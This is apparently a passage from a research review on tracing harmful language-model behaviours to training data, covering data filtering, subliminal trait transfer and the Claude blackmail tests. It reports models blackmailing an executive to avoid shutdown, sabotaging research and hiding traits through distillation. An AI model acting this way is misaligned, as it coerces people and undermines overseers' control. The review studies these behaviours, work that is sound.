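Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probing vector ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 13%. This is strong evidence that the ranking found pairs that contributed to the behaviour.

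The differences between the three methods are less certain. Removing random pairs produced rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider range than expected from the reported error margins of about half a percentage point, which reflect the choice of test prompts and not the variation between training runs. The gap between LESS (3.10%) and the probing vector (3.30%) at 12,000 pairs could easily be chance.

Switching labels reduced harmful answers the most, by 78%, but switching 30,000 labels chosen at random also reduced them by 35%. Random switching teaches the model to prefer many worse answers, which probably weakens everything it learns from preference training, including harmful compliance. Switching the labels selected by the probing vector led to 67% fewer harmful answers than random switching. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 70% after all four kinds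 of switching.

Switching which answer in a pair is preferred leaves the prompt, both answers and their source unchanged, so topic cannot explain the result as it could if the researchers had deleted the pairs. But a switched pair also teaches the model to refuse, so the effect combines removing bad examples with adding good ones. The probing vector's scores are also less likely than most to reflect topic, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The vector gave strongly negative scores to some pairs about harmful requests in which the refusal was the preferred answer.

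Xiao and Aranguri also traced the behaviour to the models that had written the answers. For each ranking method, they identified the four models whose preferred answers were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair with an answer from any of them. When the ranking used a variant of the probing vector, this lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%, the best result in the study.

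This result is harder to interpret because the experiment removed so much data. The four models had written the preferred answers in about 24% of all pairs, and the study has no baseline with four random models removed. The toxicity rating identified four entirely different models, and removing their pairs still lowered the rate to 3.03%. Many of the 20 models may have contributed to the behaviour, or removing almost any four of them might have helped.

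### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In 2026, another team tested whether filtering also removes behaviours that a model acquires in supervised fine-tuning. To make retraining feasible, they reproduced one stage of OLMo 3's training at small scale. They took the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. They then looked for behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the mid-trained one. These included refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an argument, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and putting text in bold.

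The team scored every document for each behaviour using influence functions, a probe, a comparison of activations and a language model acting as a judge. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of documents, retrained, and compared the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random documents. For most behaviours, no method did consistently better than random removal, and some did worse. In a longer test on the behaviour of presenting both sides, the team used the judge's scores to remove progressively more documents. The behaviour declined, but no faster than it did with random removal.

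Refusal was the exception, because removing the documents with the highest refusal scores reduced refusals more than random removal did, and adding such documents to a dataset of coding problems brought refusals back. Training on the coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours, even though a judge looking for documents that validate people's feelings, for example, would have no reason to choose a coding problem.

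Even if removing the top-ranked documents has no more effect than removing random ones, the top-ranked documents may still have influenced the model, since it may learn the same thing from the documents that remain. Removal tests whether a set of documents is necessary for a behaviour, while adding the set to otherwise unrelated data tests whether it is sufficient. The team ran both tests for refusal. For the other behaviours, the coding experiment shows that documents with no visible connection to a behaviour can be sufficient, which is a more serious problem for filtering than repetition across documents.

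### Did fine-tuning teach the behaviours or bring them out?

The team's preferred explanation is that fine-tuning did not teach most of these behaviours. The mid-training data already included instruction examples, from which the model may have learned an assistant persona, the whole pattern of behaviour that goes with the role. Any fine-tuning data in which an assistant answers a user, even about code, could then bring out the entire persona. If so, no particular documents would be responsible for the bold text or the balanced arguments.

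To test this, the team took answers from the fully fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model often showed the same behaviour, which suggests that it already had the tendency. But the start of an answer could itself prompt the behaviour. The team also fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. The difference between training on one subject and training on the full mixture was bigger for that version, as one would expect if mid-training had formed the persona.

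This explanation fits validating feelings less well. The continuation test suggested that fine-tuning had really taught the model both to validate feelings and to refuse, yet filtering worked only for refusal. The team also considered that coding examples might teach such behaviours in ways too subtle to show up in the scores.

The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about the developers' full training run. On a test of whether the model acted as an assistant at all, the small copy scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the mid-trained model. Some behaviours may have been too weak in the copy for any filter to reduce them noticeably. Documents that matter little in a short fine-tuning run could matter more in a full one.

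One commenter on the study also objected that people usually associate data filtering with pretraining, and the team agreed that their results do not apply there. Another questioned the team's finding that stripping bold markers from training documents did not reduce the model's use of bold text. The second commenter's quick replication suggested that removing the markers did help when they were removed from the right documents and not just from the coding data. This commenter also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, whereas the team had reported 29%, rising to 96% after fine-tuning, and suggested that different test questions might explain the gap. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning increased the use of bold text much less than the team believed.

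### A test that a finance detector would pass

Before filtering OLMo 3's data, the team checked their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest and retrained.

| Method | Risky finance removed | Ordinary chat removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
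|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Removal by source label | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

Every harmful document in this test was about finance and came from one dataset, while every harmless document came from another. A filter that searched for words like "invest" and "loan" would have removed most of the harmful examples without detecting any harm, and removing documents by source alone eliminated the misalignment (last row of the table). This weakens the team's conclusion that the methods work when the harmful data come from a known, narrow source, and that the failures on OLMo 3 therefore reflect something about broader behaviours.

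The judge probably did more than detect finance, since its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for signs such as answers that accept a mistaken assumption. But topic and harm coincided perfectly, so a judge that only detected finance would have produced the same result. The same problem affects the probe.

Even in this easy case, removing the documents selected by the influence function reduced misalignment only slightly more than removing random documents did. Random removal cut misalignment by a quarter, although the proportion of risky advice hardly changed, presumably because the model had half as much data to train on. The influence function removed more of the risky advice than the comparison of activations did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. Either the examples removed by comparing activations were more damaging, or the difference is partly chance.

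### Adding sound advice and matching by topic

One way to repair the test is to add sound financial advice. Researchers could write 6,000 good answers to the same financial questions, with a similar length and style, and include them with the risky answers and the ordinary conversations. If the same model writes both kinds of answer, the author cannot explain the difference either. Suppose each method again removes 6,000 documents, now from a total of 18,000. A finance detector that cannot tell good advice from bad would do much worse than before:

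| Method | Risky finance removed | Sound finance removed | Ordinary chat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Perfect finance detector | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Perfect detector of risky advice | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are expected values, not experimental results. The finance detector would still remove more risky advice than random removal would, so it could look like a partial success. A topic-matched baseline corrects for this. For each method, researchers count how many documents it removed from each topic, then remove the same number at random from each topic and retrain. If a method removed 5,000 finance documents and 1,000 conversations, researchers would build its baseline by removing 5,000 random finance documents, about half of them risky, and 1,000 random conversations. On average, the finance detector would only match its baseline, while a method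 that detects bad advice would beat its own baseline.

The sound advice would probably also reduce misalignment by itself, as good answers did in the experiments of Askin and colleagues, so researchers would have to measure the rate without any removal on a model trained on the new mixture. That rate might be too low for filtering to reduce it much further, in which case they could use a larger share of risky advice. The design seems workable, since filtering by influence still reduced misalignment when Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice.

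Topic matching would also help interpret the results for refusal in OLMo 3. Documents that teach refusal are mostly about dangerous or offensive requests. Random removal takes out few of these, so a filter that detected only the topic would beat random removal. The stricter comparison would remove random documents about such requests, including ones where the assistant gives a safe and helpful answer. If nearly all documents about these requests are refusals, the data lack the overlap needed to separate topic from refusal, and researchers would have to write some helpful answers.

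For OLMo 2, the probing vector's advantage could instead be larger when compared with random removal of pairs on the same subject than with ordinary random removal. Many pairs about harmful requests correctly label the refusal as the preferred response, so removing random pairs on that subject might make the model *more* compliant.

### Traits that survive filtering

As Askin and colleagues found with their student models, a model can pick up a trait from training text with no visible examples of it. This matters for fine-tuning because stronger models often write the data. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes an extreme example from a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they filtered out any reference to owls, a student model trained on the numbers named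 the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. This effect, called subliminal learning, mostly occurs when teacher and student start from the same model.

The neutral teacher makes the comparison informative, because training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal whatever the teacher's favourite is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control, training a second student in the same way on text from a teacher without the special instruction.

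Later experiments found that behaviour can transfer between different models. Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model, often denies politically sensitive facts about China. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. A classifier flagged only four of the examples as sensitive. When trained without those four, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training.

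Replacing the suspected answers changed the model's behaviour more than deleting them did. Conmy trained an Nvidia model on answers from a Gemma model that blackmails people in a test scenario, which raised the Nvidia model's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 training prompts that involved role-play left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but using another model's answers lowered it to 8.7%. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports the same pattern for Gemini, and for a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026.

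After role-play prompts are deleted, the model's behaviour in a role depends on what it learns from the teacher's other answers, which may still carry the same tendency. Replacement answers train it to act differently. Because replacement reverses the feature instead of only removing it, its large effect does not prove that the original role-play answers were the main cause of blackmail. Google DeepMind also found that changing the teacher for almost any group of prompts it tested affected blackmail. By contrast, only changes to prompts whose answers mentioned dates had an unusually large effect on doubts about the date.

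Both studies found evidence against simple versions of the persona explanation. In the Google DeepMind study, three of Gemini's traits responded differently to the same changes in data, so the student had probably not adopted a single Gemini persona. Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma from a dataset that had passed on expressions of distress. A student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed as much distress as before. Neither result rules out a more general assistant persona like the one the OLMo 3 team proposed.

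A filter may help to transmit a trait. If a teacher's bias affects which of its answers pass the filter, the set of prompts that remains contains information about the bias, even though each example looks harmless. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises this possibility for models that use tools. The evidence is weak, and in the larger models the trait still passed to the student when the filter removed little. But if filters do have this effect, inspecting documents one at a time would miss the cause.

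A teacher model's behaviour does not always transfer to its students. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher censored its answers about sensitive Chinese subjects far more than its answers to matched control questions, but the students censored no more than the original American models. The narrow subject of the training data might explain why this result differs from Conmy's, but the models and tests also differed.

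*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reported progress on finding such hidden traits. Its method, GradDiff, uses paired datasets, one from a teacher with a planted trait and one from a clean teacher, and can identify the trait even when investigators don't know in advance what it is. Investigators of a real incident seldom have a matching dataset from a clean teacher, so they would have to create one by giving the same prompts to another model.

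## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail attempts?

Anthropic's published evidence makes it fairly likely that the blackmail came from something Claude learned in pretraining, but does not show that stories about evil AI were responsible. The most direct test of Anthropic's explanation would be to remove text about evil AI from the pretraining data and retrain Claude, but Anthropic has not reported doing this. Another group's experiments on smaller models show that text about AI can affect how a model behaves, although adding text about misbehaving AI had surprisingly mixed results.

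### What Anthropic said

The blackmail happened in a test that took place in a fictional company. The model could read the company's email and send messages on its own. It found out that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. According to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Other developers' models also attempted blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives rates of 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% each for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The cause is therefore probably something these models share. They were all trained on web text, but they may also share safety training that consisted mostly of chat.

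In its best-known statement, made on X and quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". It added that its post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude Why* is less specific. It attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and says that post-training failed to discourage it. The technical companion by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), which has the same title, is closer to the statement on X, since it says Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

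Two experiments support the claim that the behaviour came from pretraining. In the first, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training did not seem to create the problem. But the run focused on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning that Kutasov and colleagues describe used only harmlessness tasks. The researchers had also considered whether training for capabilities had taught Claude to pursue goals too ruthlessly, but these runs included little or none of that training, so they are only weak evidence against it.

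The second experiment changed the AI's name in a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research. Misalignment was much higher when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, drops the safety-trained Claude character and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. The result suggests that some of the safety training was tied to the name, but it is weak evidence about where the model's expectations came from, because thrillers about human blackmailers could have produced the same result.

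### Remedies that worked

Most of Anthropic's evidence is about how to stop the behaviour. Some of the remedies use Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

| Added training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the AI resists a temptation like those in the test | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of conversations, with the AI's ethical reasoning included | 22% | 3% |
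| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories about well-behaved AI | 65% | 19% |
| Another mix of such documents and stories, over 300 million tokens | over 60% | 25% |

The first three rows average the rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last two cover blackmail only.

The advice data contained no stories about AI, and users faced the dilemmas in it. Yet 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from about 85 million tokens of conversations modelled on the test. A successful remedy does not reveal the cause, so this result does not show that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little advice about other people's dilemmas. Askin and colleagues similarly found that good answers from almost any combination of topic and task repaired their misaligned models.

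Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing the explanation by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution, none of it aimed at blackmail, and then on ordinary chat. Misalignment was significantly lower than in a model given only the chat training. But the comparison model was trained on no extra documents, so the improvement could have come from the AI characters, their decency or the constitution's values, which the researchers had supplied as a prompt for the stories. A model trained on stories about decent people would have been a useful comparison. Kutasov and colleagues say they remain unsure what the AI stories need to contain. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced this kind of misalignment by training on documents that discuss a written specification of the model's behaviour.

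### Other explanations

Four other explanations fit Anthropic's results about as well:

- **Fiction as a form.** The test resembles a thriller, with a guilty secret and a deadline. A model that continues it as a thriller will make use of the secret, whoever the main character is.
- **AI as a topic.** Claude also read news and research about AI, including sober discussions of how a system might resist shutdown. These may have shaped its expectations even though they don't portray AI as evil.
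- **Human stories of self-preservation.** Novels and court reports are full of people who threaten others to save their jobs or reputations.
- **A gap in post-training.** Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of the model using tools on its own, which developers call agentic examples.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the best evidence that human characters can influence an AI assistant. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

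The models also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. An obliging employee who turns on a colleague to save his job might therefore influence Claude more than an openly evil robot would. So might HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is courteous until the crew plans to disconnect it. The experiments did not compare human characters with AI characters, and they used fine-tuning, so they cannot show which kind matters more in pretraining.

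Anthropic's own account includes the gap in post-training. In that account, post-training failed to correct what pretraining had taught, so the gap does not compete with the other explanations in the same way. Removing text about evil AI and adding agentic examples are different changes to the training data, and if each alone would have reduced the blackmail, both the text and the gap were causes.

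Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how training documents and later fine-tuning can interact. They trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who obey a charter of rules, even when doing so costs money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%.

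The documents determined the model's choices where fine-tuning left them open, as Anthropic believes happened with Claude. But very few examples were enough to override the documents. Anthropic's results suggest Claude was harder to redirect, since training on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI resisted temptation lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. If Claude had been as easy to redirect, a few agentic examples could have prevented the blackmail regardless of what it had read.

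### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data itself. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model learned from unfiltered data. For another, they removed documents about AI and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two learned from the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

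The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles and other texts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results after all four models received the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

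| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The comparison between the two synthetic sets is the best controlled. Both sets describe AIs in the same scenarios, with similar numbers of documents and the same range of document types. Neither topic nor format can easily explain the gap between 51% and 9%, so the AIs' conduct evidently mattered. Adding text about AI also sharply reduced misalignment when the AIs in it behaved well, which counts against the simplest version of the topic explanation.

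Most of the gap, however, comes from the good examples. Compared with the unfiltered model, documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment by 36 points, while documents about misbehaving AI raised it by only 6, and did not raise it at all on the textbook scenarios. Anthropic's claim is about the harm that bad examples do, and this is much weaker evidence for that.

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. When they added the documents about misbehaving AI only during mid-training, misalignment rose to 67% before post-training and was still 42% afterwards. Web text about evil AI is presumably spread throughout Claude's pretraining data, so the model that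 ended at 21% is the closer parallel to Claude.

Filtering provides better support for Anthropic's explanation, since removing text about AI lowered misalignment on both sets of scenarios. The fall from 45% to 31% cannot be explained by the filtered model understanding the questions less well and guessing more often, because random guessing would give 50%. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral articles about machine learning and robots. It also removed a podcast transcript that contained an advertisement for a networking course and a guest's speculation about war between humans and an equally intelligent species. The comparison therefore tests the effect of removing AI as a topic, along with some unrelated material, and cannot isolate the effect of portrayals of evil AI.

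The synthetic documents also mixed science fiction with research papers and news articles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of nonfiction. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, for example by rewriting *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment much less than the main set of documents about well-behaved AI. But they rarely involved the high-stakes choices that appeared in the test, so the difference may be due to their content as well as their being fiction.

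No model received extra stories about people, so the study does not test the explanation based on human characters. Each dataset also had only one full training run. The reported error margins cover variation across eight versions of the prompt but not between training runs, which makes the 6-point differences particularly uncertain. The models chose between two written options, which is a very different task from composing a blackmail message.

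### Which web pages resemble a villainous persona?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, from features inside a model back to web pages. Their "features" are patterns in a model's activations, found with a sparse autoencoder. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful advice and looked for features that were stronger than in models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. They then amplified the most promising features in well-behaved models. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with requests to act as an evil or uncensored assistant, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time.

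To find out what kind of text activates such patterns, the researchers took a million web pages from Olmo 3's pretraining data, split equally among 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated 23 patterns. The highest-ranked pages were about villainous characters, domination and coercive control, or had a mocking tone. Many came from opinion blogs and fan sites about fictional characters. Stories about AI were not a main theme.

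This fits the explanation based on human villains, but a pattern that responds to descriptions of AI and science-fiction futures complicates it. Amplifying this pattern in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers only 4% of the time, the lowest rate among the nine patterns that caused misalignment in that model. Yet in two cases out of three, suppressing it in models already misaligned by bad advice reduced misalignment more than suppressing any of the other eight. In the model trained on bad medical advice, for example, suppressing it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 35% to 4%. Ideas about dangerous AI may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to produce it.

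The ranking shows only which pages resemble a pattern. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish which pages the model learned that pattern from, and they do not know whether the four models were trained on these pages.

They also tested whether the pages could cause misalignment by fine-tuning models on 500 or 1,000 of them, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case a third of the answers were incoherent. When models were fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, and most answers remained coherent. The rate was 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages, so the content of the selected pages contributed to the effect. In a test stratified by model and learning rate, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as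 high for the selected pages as for random ones.

The new versions differed from the originals in both format and author, so either could explain why they worked better. Testing human-written questions and answers with the same content would help to separate the two. Web text could still have contributed to Claude's behaviour, even though the original pages had a weak effect. The experiment fine-tuned a finished assistant on a thousand web pages, which mostly made it incoherent, whereas pretraining builds a model from billions of pages.

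### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate most of these explanations with a factorial design that varies the main character (AI or human), the character's conduct (villainous or decent) and the form (fiction or journalism). They would start with several thousand plots in which the main character faces dismissal or shutdown and has an improper way to prevent it. One language model would write all eight versions of each plot at the same length. A ninth dataset of the same size, on unrelated subjects, would be the control.

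The plots should not involve blackmail, so that models can't copy it in the test. All the characters should start out equally helpful, because *Story Imprinting* found that resemblance to the assistant matters. Researchers would add each dataset to the same pretraining data, already filtered to remove most text about AI, and train three models per dataset. They would then post-train two copies of each of the 27 models, one with agentic examples of good conduct under pressure and one without.

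| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Text about evil AI | Villainous AIs raise blackmail above the control, but villainous humans do not |
| AI as a topic | Documents about AI raise it even when the AI behaves decently |
| Fiction as a form | Fiction raises it more than reportage, whatever the character and conduct |
| Human stories of self-preservation | Villainous humans raise it about as much as villainous AIs do |
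| Gap in post-training | All nine datasets, including the control, lead to frequent blackmail without agentic examples and little with them |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, if depictions of villainous AIs increased blackmail attempts equally in fiction and in news reports, Anthropic's statement about "internet text" would be correct, but the press's version, which blames stories, would be too narrow.

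Without the control, researchers could not separate the harm of training on text about villainous AIs from the benefit of training on text about decent ones. In the results of Tice and colleagues, that benefit accounted for most of the gap.

A negative result for human villains would be harder to interpret than one for AI villains. Filtering can remove most text about AI from the pretraining data, but human wrongdoing is so common in writing that the control model would already have been trained on a lot of it. Adding another 1% might change nothing even if stories about human villains were the main cause of the blackmail.

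The experiment would show what effects each kind of text can have, but the effect on Claude also depends on how much of that text was in its training data and when it was used. Anthropic could test the effect on Claude by removing portrayals of evil AI from part of the training data, retraining, and comparing the result with a model retrained without the same amount of other text about AI.

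## Do these methods work on large, mixed pretraining corpora?

These methods work only in part on large, mixed pretraining corpora. Researchers have changed the text in such corpora, trained whole models on the result and measured changes in harmful behaviour. But no published study appears to have adjusted a full corpus for topic and source, attributed a harmful behaviour to a feature of the documents, and then confirmed the attribution by retraining. Such a study would need many expensive training runs, and its result could depend heavily on what else is in the corpus.

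### Filtering the whole corpus

In an early and unusually large set of experiments in 2023, Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on versions of C4 or the Pile, varying the toxicity filter, the quality filter, the sources or the year of collection. Removing more toxic text made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4, so some of the lost ability may be due to having less data.

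Quality filters made the models' output more toxic whether they removed the lowest-quality text or the highest-quality text. Toxic documents tend to score higher for quality than others, so removing the lowest-quality text could raise the share of toxic text. That might explain the increase in toxicity in that case, but not why removing the highest-quality text had the same effect.

The measured characteristics of a source also poorly predicted the effects of filtering, and in some cases suggested the opposite of what happened. Quality filtering helped most with questions from academic and biomedical fields, even though text from those fields had low quality scores. It made the models worse at questions about books, which had high scores.

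Longpre and colleagues also removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile. The table gives the percentage change in toxic output, averaged over three tests.

| Source removed | Share of the data removed | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (a web collection) | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2% |
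| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

The effect of a source evidently doesn't depend on its size alone. However, about two-thirds of the fall in score when books are removed comes from a single test, on which the score went from 4.6 to 4.0 with error margins of 0.7 and 0.8. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so the order of the sources could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Removing books removes long, well-edited documents as well as profanity, so the experiment measures the effect of a source and not of toxicity.

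### Toxic text from one forum

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested toxicity more directly by adding 4chan posts to C4. The researchers kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training OLMo-1B twice at each step. The models' output became steadily more toxic as the share rose. But when they used activation steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, output was least toxic at an intermediate share of 4chan text. They suggest that toxic training text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress. Probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none.

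Because all the added toxic text came from 4chan, the slang, length or subject of the posts could have affected the models as much as their toxicity. The total amount of text also grew, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more toxic text had more training.

A factorial version would add the same amount of toxic or civil text from either 4chan or other websites. If toxicity were responsible, toxic text from other sites would have a similar effect and civil 4chan posts would not. 4chan may have too few civil posts, so researchers might have to rewrite toxic ones.

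### Removing a topic removes knowledge

Filtering has worked best when the aim was to remove knowledge of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from educational web pages. Their classifier labelled individual tokens, so they could remove one medical sentence and keep the rest of the page. They either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

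The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with results matching those of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about the same in other subjects. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

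A filter for dangerous knowledge had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing on a larger pool of text to keep the number of examples equal. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

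Chen and colleagues' results also show why researchers need to retrain. The classifier that best identified harmful documents in a synthetic test was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents.

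None of this shows that filtering would work as well on a disposition such as contempt or a willingness to deceive. Most medical knowledge comes from medical text, so removing that text removes nearly everything the model could learn it from. But a model could learn contempt from posts about football, tax or cooking. The medical experiment targeted the topic itself, which would be a confounder in an investigation of contempt.

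Rathi and Radford describe a related difference between medicine and toxicity. After they trained models to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. They suggest that it only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in a toxic sentence in other contexts. They expect their results to extend to filtering for misalignment but did not test this.

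Other training text can also counteract a disposition. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Even a filter that removed every bad example would not add good ones for the model to learn from.

### Choosing documents by coin toss

Random assignment can separate the effect of a text from that of its source, even within a large training run. The best example is the October 2026 experiment on OLMo 2, in which Banaei and colleagues randomly chose which document of each matched pair to insert. They grouped documents from the same source by length, sorted each group by how well the model could already predict them, and paired neighbours. The inserted documents replaced only about 0.2% of the text blocks in the developer's training sequence.

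A test of whether a model trained on certain documents can fail when the comparison documents come from a different source. Researchers compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the training data. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers, because training on other arXiv papers had improved its predictions for these too.

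Within a single training run, 13 pairs of matched documents were enough to detect with 80% power that the model had trained on a collection, meaning that the test would succeed in 80% of repeats. The number can be this small because each document has its own outcome, which is how well the model predicts it. An experiment on harmful behaviour has only one outcome per model, however many documents it inserts.

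To adapt the method, researchers would first need to pair sarcastic documents with sincere ones on the same topic, from the same source and of similar length. Matching on difficulty would be riskier, because sarcasm may itself make a text harder to predict.

They would also have to toss the coin only once per training run, inserting either all the sarcastic documents or all the sincere ones. If they tossed it separately for each of 7,814 pairs, the share of sarcastic documents would typically differ from 50% by only about 0.6 points, so every model would have nearly the same training data. After many runs, they could give every model the same post-training and compare how often the two groups belittle users.

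The inserted text might also have to be much larger. Banaei and colleagues inserted 67 million tokens, or 0.135% of the training stage, whereas Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents made up about 1% of their training data. A small amount of text can have a lasting effect on prediction, since 89% of the average effect remained after the full post-training. But a model may become slightly better at predicting a sarcastic post without becoming more sarcastic.

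### When documents change one another's effects

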